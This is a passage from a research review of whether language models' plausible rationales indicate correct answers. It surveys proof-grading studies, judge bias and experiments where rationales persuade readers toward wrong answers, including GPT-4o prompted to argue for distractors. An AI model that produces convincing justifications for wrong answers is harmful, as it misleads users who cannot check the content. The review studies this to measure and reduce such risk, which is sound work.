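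The standard of soundness probably explains much of this difference. One error Guo and colleagues recorded is "solution by guess", which includes assuming that a pattern found in a few cases always holds. In competition problems the pattern is often real, so a model can reach the correct answer without proving it. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 correct answers out of 31 but no sound solutions.

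With a standard that no wrong answer can meet, the chance that an answer is correct despite a flaw in its reasoning is:

A(1 − H) / (1 − AH)

As before, A is the model's accuracy, and H is now the share of correct answers whose rationales are sound. If A is 0.80 and H is 0.50, 67% of the answers with flawed rationales are still correct. If H rises to 0.90, that share falls to 29%. A flaw is therefore strong evidence that the answer is wrong only if the model usually reasons soundly when it is right.

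How often a correct answer comes with a flawed proof varies a great deal between models. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges, mostly former International Mathematical Olympiad contestants or near-qualifiers, graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. On problems from competitions that ask only for a final answer, the judges checked the proofs behind correct answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by only 8 percentage points but lowered o3's by almost 30, to 59.5%. So about a third of o3's correct answers lacked a valid proof, compared with fewer than a tenth of Gemini's. An error in a proof would therefore be a much stronger sign of a wrong answer from Gemini than from o3.

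Even these judges missed some errors. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the agreement rate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time.

The link between correct answers and sound proofs is also only moderate on harder mathematics. *IMProofBench* (2025) includes 40 research-level problems that require a proof and also include shorter questions with definite answers. On these problems, scores for the definite answers had a correlation of 0.51 with human graders' scores for the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the definite answers and completely solved an estimated 49% of all the problems, but these figures cover different sets of problems, so the gap between them isn't the share of correct answers with faulty proofs.

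The most recent study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Physicists looked for the earliest false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated where it was in all 237. The lead author combined the labels, settling disagreements without seeing who had proposed each label.

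| Solution | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

Answers whose solutions contained a false step were correct 22% of the time, compared with 65% for all answers. An error was a much stronger sign of a wrong answer here than in Guo and colleagues' study, because 84% of the correct answers had solutions with no false steps.

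Most of the errors behind correct answers were also harmless. Of the 24, eight were in an exploratory branch or were later repaired by the model, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the result. Only two undermined the argument. In one of these, the question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency falls, but its reason was that the amplitude, a different quantity, decreases.

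How often correct answers seem to rest on faulty reasoning therefore depends heavily on what counts as a fault. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) counts only very low scores for the reasoning process, which it finds for 66 of 996 correct answers to mathematics problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) has a category for "miracle steps", where a solution suddenly reaches the correct answer despite invalid steps. It doesn't count errors that the model corrects, whereas Yeadon and colleagues do.

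| Study | Models | What counts as a fault | Share of correct answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Any step that doesn't follow, including guesses | 50% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | o3 | Invalid proof | About 33% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Invalid proof | Under 10% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any false step | 16% |
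| Yeadon and colleagues | The same three | False step that undermines the argument | 1% |
| *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* | Several | Very low process score | 7% |

The newer models have lower rates, but the problems and standards differ too much for the table to show a trend.

In the mathematics and physics studies, the judges generally had a reference answer or solution. A judge who knows that an answer is wrong knows there must be an error and can keep looking until they find it. When the answer is correct, the same judge may stop looking too soon, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed subtle errors for this reason. A judge without the reference would find fewer of the errors behind wrong answers, so the rationales that seemed sound would no longer all lead to correct answers.

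Reference answers can themselves be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept. Without those corrections, some sound solutions would have counted as convincing rationales for wrong answers.

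## Why plausible rationales and correct answers go together, and what can inflate the link

Plausible rationales may accompany correct answers because both depend on the same knowledge. A model that has learned that nobody can drive a computer can pick out the nonsensical sentence and explain what is wrong with it. Without that knowledge, it has to guess and then write a rationale for its guess.

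If this explains the link Chen, Yen and colleagues found on their four tasks, ratings of rationales are evidence of what the model has learned, and they should also help readers who don't know the answers. But the link could also come from the judges' own knowledge or from how the datasets label and explain their answers, in which case the ratings might not help those readers at all.

### Shared knowledge

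A few assumptions make this explanation precise. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among n options on the rest. Its accuracy is then:

A = k + (1 − k)/n

Suppose also that judges find a share h of the rationales plausible when the model knows the answer, and a smaller share g when it guesses. Every wrong answer is a guess, so the share of wrong answers with plausible rationales is F = g. The correct answers include some lucky guesses, so the share of correct answers with plausible rationales is:

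H = (kh + (1 − k)g/n) / A

On ComVE, where each question has two options, 90 of the 100 answers in the reconstructed sample were correct. That score would result from 80 known answers and 20 random guesses, ten of them right and ten wrong. To match the judges' verdicts, 73% of the rationales for known answers and 20% of those for guesses would have to be plausible.

If this account is right, rationales for lucky guesses should be as weak as rationales for wrong answers. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same question several times, since its answers should vary more when it is guessing.

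The account leaves out false beliefs. A model that has learned that whales are fish will get some questions about whales wrong but give coherent reasons for its answers. Shared knowledge should therefore link plausible rationales to correct answers strongly when a model's errors come from ignorance, and more weakly when they come from misconceptions.

### What the association tests measured

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith tested whether a model's labels and rationales depend on the same information. If labels and rationales didn't, shared knowledge could hardly explain why plausible rationales and correct answers go together. The researchers trained T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters, to label and explain the sentence pairs in E-SNLI and the commonsense questions in two versions of CoS-E.

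One test added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the input. With moderate noise, the model still answered that people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun, and its rationale still made sense. With more noise, it no longer gave a usable answer, and its rationale became "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the dataset, the model's answers and rationales broke down at about the same level of noise.

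In the other test, the researchers estimated which input words mattered most to the label, hid them, and retrained the model. This made the rationales worse than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most to the rationale likewise made the labels less accurate.

These results suggest that labels and rationales draw on the same parts of the input, which the shared-knowledge explanation requires. The researchers describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient for showing that rationales are faithful. The tests also provide little evidence of correctness, because a model that misreads a question can base both its answer and its rationale on that misreading.

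Part of the result also comes from how rationale quality is measured. The score is the accuracy of a second model that reads the question and the rationale, minus the accuracy of a model that reads only the question. Accuracy means matching the gold label, so a rationale that argues well for a wrong answer lowers the score. The researchers acknowledge that a low score may reflect wrong labels instead of poor rationales. So when noise makes the model's answers wrong, the score would tend to fall even if the rationales still supported those answers.

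The same experiments give more direct evidence of what the rationales convey. The table shows how often the reading models chose the gold label (calculated from the published differences) and the accuracy of the model that wrote the rationales.

| Dataset | Reader with no rationale | Reader with human rationale | Reader with model's rationale | Model that wrote the rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
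| E-SNLI | 91.0 | 98.7 | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| CoS-E, first version | 69.2 | 90.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| CoS-E, second version | 61.8 | 80.8 | 55.7 | 55.6 |

With the model's rationales, the readers were about as accurate as the model, and on CoS-E they were less accurate than readers given no rationale. They probably adopted whatever answer the rationale supported, because they had trained only on human rationales for correct answers and so hadn't learned to discount a rationale. A rationale can therefore be strongly associated with the model's answer without helping a reader that accepts every rationale tell whether the answer is right.

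### Judges who know the right answer

If judges mark down the couch rationale only because they know "couch" is wrong, their ratings could show a link between plausibility and correctness even if rationales for right and wrong answers were equally good.

In the reconstructed counts for ComVE, judges found 67% of rationales plausible when the answer was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For this bias to explain the whole link, judges would have had to reject 70% of the rationales for wrong answers that they would otherwise have approved. The same calculation gives 68% for SBIC, 28% for ECQA and 23% for E-SNLI.

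The differences between ComVE and ECQA fit this explanation. People almost always know which ComVE sentence is nonsensical, and judges rejected most rationales for wrong answers on that dataset. On ECQA, where even crowdworkers with instructions struggled to pick the gold label, judges approved 62% of the rationales for wrong answers. But absurd answers are also harder to defend, so judges with no bias could have produced the same pattern.

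A judge who knows the right answer may notice a real fault in a rationale, such as a false premise, that others miss. This is the best reply to the charge of bias. The low rating is then deserved, but it still depends on knowledge that the people who most need help may not have.

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues had GPT-3 explain the gold labels, so no judge had a wrong answer to penalize. Their study therefore provides indirect evidence about the bias. The table gives the average ratings, from −1 to 1, for questions that GPT-3 got right and wrong when asked separately.

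| Quality | Commonsense questions: GPT-3 right | Commonsense questions: GPT-3 wrong | SNLI: GPT-3 right | SNLI: GPT-3 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable overall | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supports the label | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Factual | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Adds new information | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

We would expect the equal acceptability ratings on the commonsense questions if the usual link came from judges marking down wrong answers, or if correct answers were easier to justify whatever the model knew. The ratings count against shared knowledge as an explanation, because GPT-3 could apparently give acceptable reasons for answers it had failed to find.

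But the ratings of whether an explanation supports the label favour shared knowledge as the reason for the link. An average of 0.7 means about 85% of these ratings were favourable, and an average of 0.3 means about 65% were. Support is also closer to plausibility than overall acceptability is, and judges agreed on it more (an alpha of 0.45 against 0.28). However, judges rated support only for explanations they thought added new information.

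The SNLI results point the other way, but they are weak evidence. Judges hardly agreed on whether those explanations supported the label (alpha was 0.04). GPT-3 also labelled only 46% of the pairs correctly, with three options to choose from. Under the guessing assumptions above, it would have labelled 19% of the pairs correctly without guessing and another 27% by luck, so lucky guesses would make up more than half of the "right" column.

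All of this evidence is only suggestive, because without rationales for wrong answers the experiment can't show whether judges would have marked them down.

### Stock rationales

On SBIC, a rationale's score depends heavily on whether it is the stock sentence for inoffensive posts. Even human-written rationales averaged 94.7 out of 100 for inoffensive posts and only 64.9 for offensive ones. Rationales from the smallest model that Marasović and colleagues tested, with about 200 million parameters, averaged 94.6 and 21.4. A model can evidently get a top rating for the stock sentence even if it can explain very little.

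This can link plausibility to correctness even when the two are unrelated among answers with the same label. Suppose a model labels 100 posts "not offensive" and 100 "offensive". Judges find 90% of the rationales for "not offensive" plausible and 40% of those for "offensive", whether or not the answer is right.

| Model's label | Correct answers | Plausible among correct | Wrong answers | Plausible among wrong |
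|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Offensive | 60 | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| Total | 150 | 105 (70%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |

Overall, 81% of the answers with plausible rationales are correct, compared with 64% of the others. This difference arises entirely because the model is more accurate when it answers "not offensive". If it were less accurate with that label, the stock sentence would weaken or reverse the link.

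Chen, Yen and colleagues don't report results by label, so it is unclear how much of the SBIC result arose this way. Label effects alone probably wouldn't produce it. UnifiedQA-3B scored 94.6 for inoffensive posts and 33.8 for offensive ones. If we treat these scores as rough percentages of plausible rationales, label effects alone would make at least a third of the rationales for wrong answers plausible, even if every wrong answer was "offensive". The judges found fewer, 5 of 22, though the difference could be due to chance.

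The stock sentence also just restates the label, so a judge has nothing else to assess. A judge who rejects the claim that a plainly offensive post implies nothing offensive is really judging the answer. GPT-3's explanations have a similar weakness. When asked to explain why the result of applying for a job is "being employed", it wrote that applying can result in being employed, "which is a positive outcome". Judges found that its explanations of commonsense questions added something new in only about 55% of their ratings, on average.

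Stock rationales can't account for the link on ComVE, where the labels only mark which of two sentences is nonsensical and neither label has a stock explanation. On E-SNLI, however, differences between labels could strengthen or weaken the link. T5-3B's rationales had average plausibility scores of 27.1 for entailment, 46.8 for neutral pairs and 50.9 for contradictions. Marasović and colleagues recommend reporting plausibility scores separately for each label, and it would help to measure the link to correctness that way too.

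### Disputed gold labels

Errors in the gold labels usually make the link look weaker. If the dataset marks a sensible answer as wrong, a good rationale for that answer is counted as "plausible but incorrect".

For example, the options for the question about applying for a job include "being employed" (the gold label) and "anxiety and fear". Many applications fail, and many applicants are anxious, so a model could make a reasonable case for "anxiety and fear" and still get no credit. Such cases arise partly because, as Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues note, the dataset's creators deliberately collected wrong options that would make the task difficult.

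A few disputed labels could noticeably change the ECQA results. Of the 29 wrong answers in the reconstructed sample, 18 had plausible rationales. If six of those 18 answers were as good as the gold labels, counting them as correct would raise the likelihood ratio from 1.4 to 1.7, and the share of correct answers among those with plausible rationales from 77% to 85%.

A mistaken gold label can also make a poor answer count as correct. Such an answer will often have an implausible rationale, which again weakens the measured link. But researchers shouldn't discard every wrong answer that has a convincing rationale, because those are the cases that mislead readers. People who haven't seen the model's answer or rationale should decide which labels are in doubt.

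### Comparisons between models

We might expect better models to give both more correct answers and more plausible rationales. The FEB results for UnifiedQA on ComVE fit this expectation, with accuracies of 67.3%, 81.3% and 89.0% for the three model sizes and plausibility scores of 13.8, 25.6 and 33.4. The results for GPT-3 do not, since it was less accurate than the 3B models on three of the four tasks but gave more plausible rationales (though on E-SNLI the difference in plausibility was well within the margin of error).

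GPT-3 also learned the tasks differently, from 28 to 45 examples in its prompt rather than through further training. That difference may have affected answers and rationales separately, and it is unrelated to whether a given model explains its correct answers better than its wrong ones.

The link that Yang and colleagues found between models' accuracy and their acceptability scores is also hard to interpret, because the program that assigned the scores always received the gold label. When a model gave a wrong answer, the program assessed its explanation as a defence of the gold label rather than of the model's own answer. An explanation that argued well for "contradiction" would probably get a low score if the gold label was "entailment". More accurate models have fewer such mismatches, so their scores would be higher even if their explanations were no better.

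The same problem affects a comparison within individual models. Yang and colleagues grouped answers from two of their best models by acceptability score and found that accuracy rose with the score, especially below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a wrong answer would tend to lower the score whatever the quality of its explanation, so this pattern may overstate the link between plausible explanations and correct answers.

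Human judges in that study rated explanations only for correct answers, so their ratings avoid the mismatch but can't test the link between plausibility and correctness. They do show that models with similar accuracy can differ in how plausible their explanations are. The researchers chose 13 models with similar performance on the labels, yet the models' average human ratings ranged from 0.41 to 0.68.

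Training data can also change how explanations score without changing accuracy much. Two versions of T5-Large, trained on different datasets, had almost the same average scores for their labels (56.3 and 56.9 out of 100), but their explanations averaged 34.3 and 19.1 for acceptability. The first version was trained on explanations from E-SNLI, and the scoring program was also trained on SNLI data, so it may have given higher scores to a familiar style.

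### Predicting the model's other answers

If a plausible rationale reflects knowledge that the model uses, it should help people predict how the model will answer related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people should predict that it will also say penguins can fly, even though that answer is false.

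The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their answers to yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They then used other prompts to generate related questions, and people inferred from each explanation how the model would answer them. Precision, the share of these inferences that matched the model's actual answers, ranged from 77% to 84%, depending on the model and whether it gave the explanation before or after its answer.

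When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but readers couldn't rely on it to predict the model's other answers.

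The researchers also had people rate the plausibility of four explanations for each question, one from each combination of model and order. For each question, they calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision across the four explanations. These correlations averaged 0.01, or 0.02 using rank correlation. The correlation between different people's plausibility ratings was about 0.38, which is high enough that a strong correlation between plausibility and precision would still have been detectable, even though disagreement between raters can weaken it.

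This finding weakens the case for treating a plausible rationale as a sign of the model's knowledge. The correlations compare explanations of the same question, so the finding doesn't directly contradict a link between plausibility and correctness. Rationales might still be more plausible on questions the model answers correctly. Ratings in this study also covered factual accuracy and coherence, so they measured more than how well a rationale justifies an answer.

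Another result from the study supports the shared-knowledge explanation. When the researchers made a model explain the wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly, precision fell from 83% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Rationales for answers the model would normally give matched its other answers far better than rationales for imposed answers. But models give most wrong answers without being made to, and if a misconception leads to such an answer, the rationale could match the model's other answers just as well.

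Later work has found that explanations can increase people's confidence much more than their ability to predict a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanations. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In some cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. The study didn't collect plausibility ratings, so its results can't be used to update the correlation that Chen, Zhong and colleagues found.

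Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, test explanations by editing the prompt. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. An AI agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The researchers describe such explanations as often compelling but expect many to be partly wrong, so they use the edits' measured effects to evaluate predictions. These explanations come from an outside investigator, but researchers could check a model's own rationales the same way.

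### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test most of these explanations together. A single model would answer a large set of questions, then write two rationales for each question, one for the gold label and one for a wrong option. If the model had answered incorrectly, the wrong option would be its own answer. The model would write every rationale after the answer was fixed, so that the order was the same throughout.

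One group of judges would see the gold label beside each pair. A second group would treat every answer they saw as correct, as the judges did in the study by Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues. No judge should rate both rationales for the same question. A third group would answer the questions without seeing any model output. Their answers would show which gold labels are in dispute and how obvious the right answers are.

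| Explanation | What the experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Rationales for the gold label are more plausible on questions the model answered correctly by itself |
| Correct answers are easier to justify | Rationales for the gold label are more plausible than those for wrong options, even when judges treat both as correct |
| Judges mark down wrong answers | The difference between right and wrong answers is larger when judges see the gold label |
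| Stock rationales | The difference shrinks when the comparison covers only answers with the same label |
| Disputed gold labels | The difference grows when the analysis leaves out disputed questions |

Several of these explanations could be right at once, and the design would help estimate the size of each effect. Judges told to treat an answer as correct will still remember what they know, so the researchers should include some questions that few judges can answer. They should also analyse rationales that only restate the answer separately from the rest.

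The model would need to make enough mistakes of its own for a precise estimate of the share that come with plausible rationales. With 200 wrong answers, an estimate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either side. A model with 66% accuracy, like UnifiedQA-3B on ECQA, would have to answer about 600 questions to make 200 mistakes.

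## How convincing rationales for wrong answers are

Chen, Yen and colleagues used a small model with very little training on each task, yet judges found about 62% of its rationales for wrong ECQA answers plausible. More recent studies have used stronger models and measured how far the models' explanations move readers towards a wrong answer.

### Arguing for a wrong answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* uses 100 commonsense questions, half from Social IQA (SIQA), which covers everyday social situations, and half from CommonsenseQA (CQA), the source of the questions in ECQA. Each question has two answers, the gold answer and one distractor picked at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two rationales for each of these 200 answers, one arguing that it was plausible and one arguing that it wasn't. Five people rated each answer from 1 ("Impossible") to 5 ("Very Likely") after reading the argument for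 it, five after reading the argument against it, and five after reading both.

The table gives the average ratings. Those without a rationale come from an earlier study that used the same scale.

| Dataset | Rationale shown | Gold answer | Distractor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| SIQA | For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| SIQA | Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
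| SIQA | Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |
| CQA | None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| CQA | For the answer | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| CQA | Against the answer | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| CQA | Both | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

A model normally argues for the answer it gives, so the supporting rationales are closest to ordinary use. They raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on SIQA and 0.45 on CQA, and lowered the average rating of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Judges still rated right answers higher on average, but the gap shrank by more than 40%, from 1.76 points to 1.03 on SIQA and from 1.94 to 1.05 on CQA.

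Surprisingly, arguments for right answers made people doubt them. The researchers suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that people in conversation should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Arguing that an obvious answer is plausible therefore seems to imply that it is only plausible. For example, one question describes a teacher playing an upright piano and asks where the students were. The rating of the gold answer, "music room", fell by a full point when judges read that it was plausible because schools often keep pianos there.

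The wording of the scale may also have contributed. Its middle option, 3, is "Plausible", and some of the rationales use that word to describe the answer. If judges took it as a hint, they would have rated right answers lower and wrong answers higher, both closer to 3, as they did. The study doesn't test either explanation.

Since the ratings without rationales came from an earlier study, a change of judges could account for part of the shift. Comparisons among the new ratings avoid this problem. Judges rated wrong answers almost a point higher after an argument for them than after an argument against them (2.81 versus 1.85 on SIQA, 2.86 versus 1.96 on CQA). On SIQA, they rated wrong answers with an argument for them slightly higher than right answers with an argument against them (2.81 versus 2.72).

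Reading both sides didn't restore the original gap. On CQA, the gap was larger after reading both sides than after reading only a supporting argument (1.46 versus 1.05), but on SIQA, the two gaps were almost the same (0.97 versus 1.03).

The judges rated the answer, so their ratings don't show how many rationales for wrong answers they would have called a good justification.

GPT-4o also didn't choose the answers it defended. The researchers prompted it to argue for the given answer "no matter what" and to be as creative as necessary. They had selected GPT-4o over three other models because four annotators most often picked its rationales as the best and most believable. A model explaining its own mistake might be less persuasive without such instructions. But it might also be more persuasive, because a model's own mistakes are probably more tempting than distractors picked at random. Some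 of the random distractors were hard to defend. For example, the distractor for a question about what Quinn will want to do after moving house was "reload his things", and GPT-4o's argument for that answer lowered the answer's rating by 1.2 points.

### Readers who cannot check the content

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used 12 factual questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The researchers had prepared Theta's explanations in advance by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. They randomly varied whether a response was right, whether it included an explanation and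 whether it included links to sources. They preregistered the design and analysis.

| Theta's response | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Justification rating, right answers | Justification rating, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

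When there were no sources, explanations made participants 11.0 percentage points more likely to follow Theta if it was right and 4.6 points more likely if it was wrong. For right answers, the researchers' regression model implies that an explanation multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.8. Taken alone, the increase for wrong answers could be due to chance, but the researchers report no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65.3% to 27.6%.

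Sources were more helpful. Without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0 points. Discriminability (d′) was −0.33 for bare answers, −0.17 with explanations, 0.15 with sources and 0.10 with both. The negative values mean participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong.

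The study's closest measure of plausibility is participants' rating, from 1 to 7, of whether a response "offers good justification for its answer". When responses included an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.24 to 0.26 (treating the two sets of ratings as independent), so any real difference was small, and trusting the answers with the best justifications would have done almost nothing to help a reader avoid wrong ones.

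On these questions, people who didn't know the answer found ChatGPT's rationales for wrong answers as convincing as its rationales for right ones. This may not hold when the wrong answer is the model's own mistake. ChatGPT may have known the right answer and used that knowledge to write a convincing case for the wrong one, whereas a model that makes a mistake through ignorance wouldn't have that knowledge to use.

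When a response had both an explanation and sources, the justification ratings did differ, at 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones (the confidence interval for the difference is about 0.3 to 0.8). The researchers found that the sources were real and tended to be accurate, so participants could use them to check the explanation, but 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When people did open one, their justification ratings averaged 5.04 for right answers and 4.08 for wrong ones. When they had links but opened none, the averages were 5.29 and 4.87. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap may be larger after clicking partly because more careful readers clicked, or because people clicked when an explanation already looked doubtful.

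In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones from the models' default explanations. A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations' length and how confident they sounded. On trivia questions, the long explanations had a median of 95 words and the short ones 24. The shortest responses, at about nine words, stated only how sure the model was of its answer.

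Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the shortest responses, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. Both figures are lower than the 59% to 60% for default explanations. This may be because the researchers varied the tone without regard to how confident the model was, so "I am sure" was as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one.

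Length had little effect on ratings in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. However, the prompts limited those rationales to two sentences, so their lengths can't have varied much.

Participants in the confidence study also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The models' overall accuracy was about 50%, so participants tended to reject answers that were more likely than average to be wrong, but they didn't know enough to replace them with better ones. On questions answered by GPT-3.5, participants who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% were not measurably better at spotting wrong answers.

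### Whether a rationale helps people answer

A reader may also use a rationale to work out the answer. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had five crowdworkers answer each question before and after reading a model's rationale. The questions came from StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, and OBQA, which covers school science. They called a rationale useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right, and not useful if the majority answer was wrong afterwards. If the majority answer was right both times, they counted the effect as unclear.

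The table shows results for the largest of the three models and for the most accurate, T5-Large (770 million parameters). All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Wrong before, right after | Right both times | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | GPT-3 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 53.9 | 25.8 |
| StrategyQA | T5-Large | 67.0 | 15.1 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| OBQA | GPT-3 | 55.6 | 16.1 | 29.7 | 54.2 |
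| OBQA | T5-Large | 65.7 | 14.9 | 25.3 | 59.8 |

Joshi and colleagues describe the rationales in the last column as misleading. But that column includes both questions where a rationale turned a right answer into a wrong one and questions that people got wrong both times. The published figures don't separate the two, so it is unclear whether the rationales did more good than harm overall.

T5-Large answered more StrategyQA questions correctly than GPT-3, but readers were less accurate after reading its rationales. The majority of readers was right on 56% of questions with T5-Large's rationales and on 74% with GPT-3's.

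Joshi and colleagues reported almost no association, on individual questions, between whether the model's answer was correct and whether its rationale was useful. They measured this with Theil's U, the share of uncertainty about one variable that is removed by knowing the other. It was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OBQA for all three models together, and 0.111 and 0.092 for GPT-3 alone. But Theil's U behaves like a squared correlation, so even moderate associations produce small values. For two evenly split yes-or-no variables, a U of 0.035 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, and 0.111 to about 0.39. For GPT-3, a correct answer may therefore have been a better sign of a useful rationale than the researchers' description suggests.

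A rationale can also lead readers to the right answer with false facts. One question asks whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale dated the start of that movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and gave Capone's birth year as 1888. Readers changed their answer to "yes", which is correct, but a judge who knew the history would have rated the rationale poorly.

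The researchers wrote new questions related to the StrategyQA ones to test whether readers had learned anything they could apply elsewhere. Some rephrased the original question, some changed it so that the answer flipped, and others needed similar reasoning. For example, people might read a rationale about whether fruits rich in vitamin C can be bad for health, and then answer whether oranges can be. Useful rationales made people more accurate on the new questions. Rationales classed as not useful often made them less accurate, including on questions they had answered correctly before reading. This is better evidence than the table that rationales can mislead people, because it compares accuracy before and after reading them.

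Joshi and colleagues also had people rate the StrategyQA rationales on eight properties and looked for combinations that predicted usefulness. The best combination did not include whether the rationale supported the model's own answer. They point out that a rationale can support a wrong answer and so lead the reader to it.

### Readers who catch the error

People who know the subject are harder to mislead. In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks*, Mishra, Rahman and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people at an industrial research lab to answer 15 questions from CQA and OBQA. After each question, participants saw an answer from a separate question-answering model and a rationale for it by GPT-3.5. They said whether they agreed with the answer and rated the rationale from 1 ("actively misleading") to 7 ("helpful"). For half of the participants, about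 66% of the answers shown were correct, and for the other half, about 90% were.

The first group agreed with 67% of the model's answers and the second with 86%. These figures are close to the model's accuracy, as we would expect if participants caught most of its mistakes despite the rationales. The paper doesn't report agreement separately for right and wrong answers, so participants could also have accepted some wrong answers and rejected a similar number of right ones. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which probably made them harder to persuade.

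The group that judged the less accurate model rated its rationales lower, even when they agreed with the answer, and reported less confidence in the rationales in a survey afterwards. A judge's rating may therefore depend partly on the other mistakes they have seen the model make. This would help when comparing models, because a less accurate model would get lower ratings. But it could make a single model's mistakes harder to find, because its good rationales would get lower ratings too.

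Mishra and colleagues put human accuracy on OBQA at 91.7%, so it is surprising that most of Joshi and colleagues' crowdworkers were wrong on more than half of the questions after reading a rationale. Either the rationales misled many people, or these crowdworkers found the questions much harder than people usually do.

A contradiction in an explanation can also make readers less likely to follow a wrong answer. In the experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Without an explanation, they followed wrong answers about 73% of the time.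 They also rated the justification lower when it was inconsistent (5.13, compared with 5.59 when it was consistent).

Even so, about seven in ten participants accepted an answer that contradicted its own explanation. The size of the effect is uncertain, because ChatGPT happened to produce these contradictions on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in difficulty.

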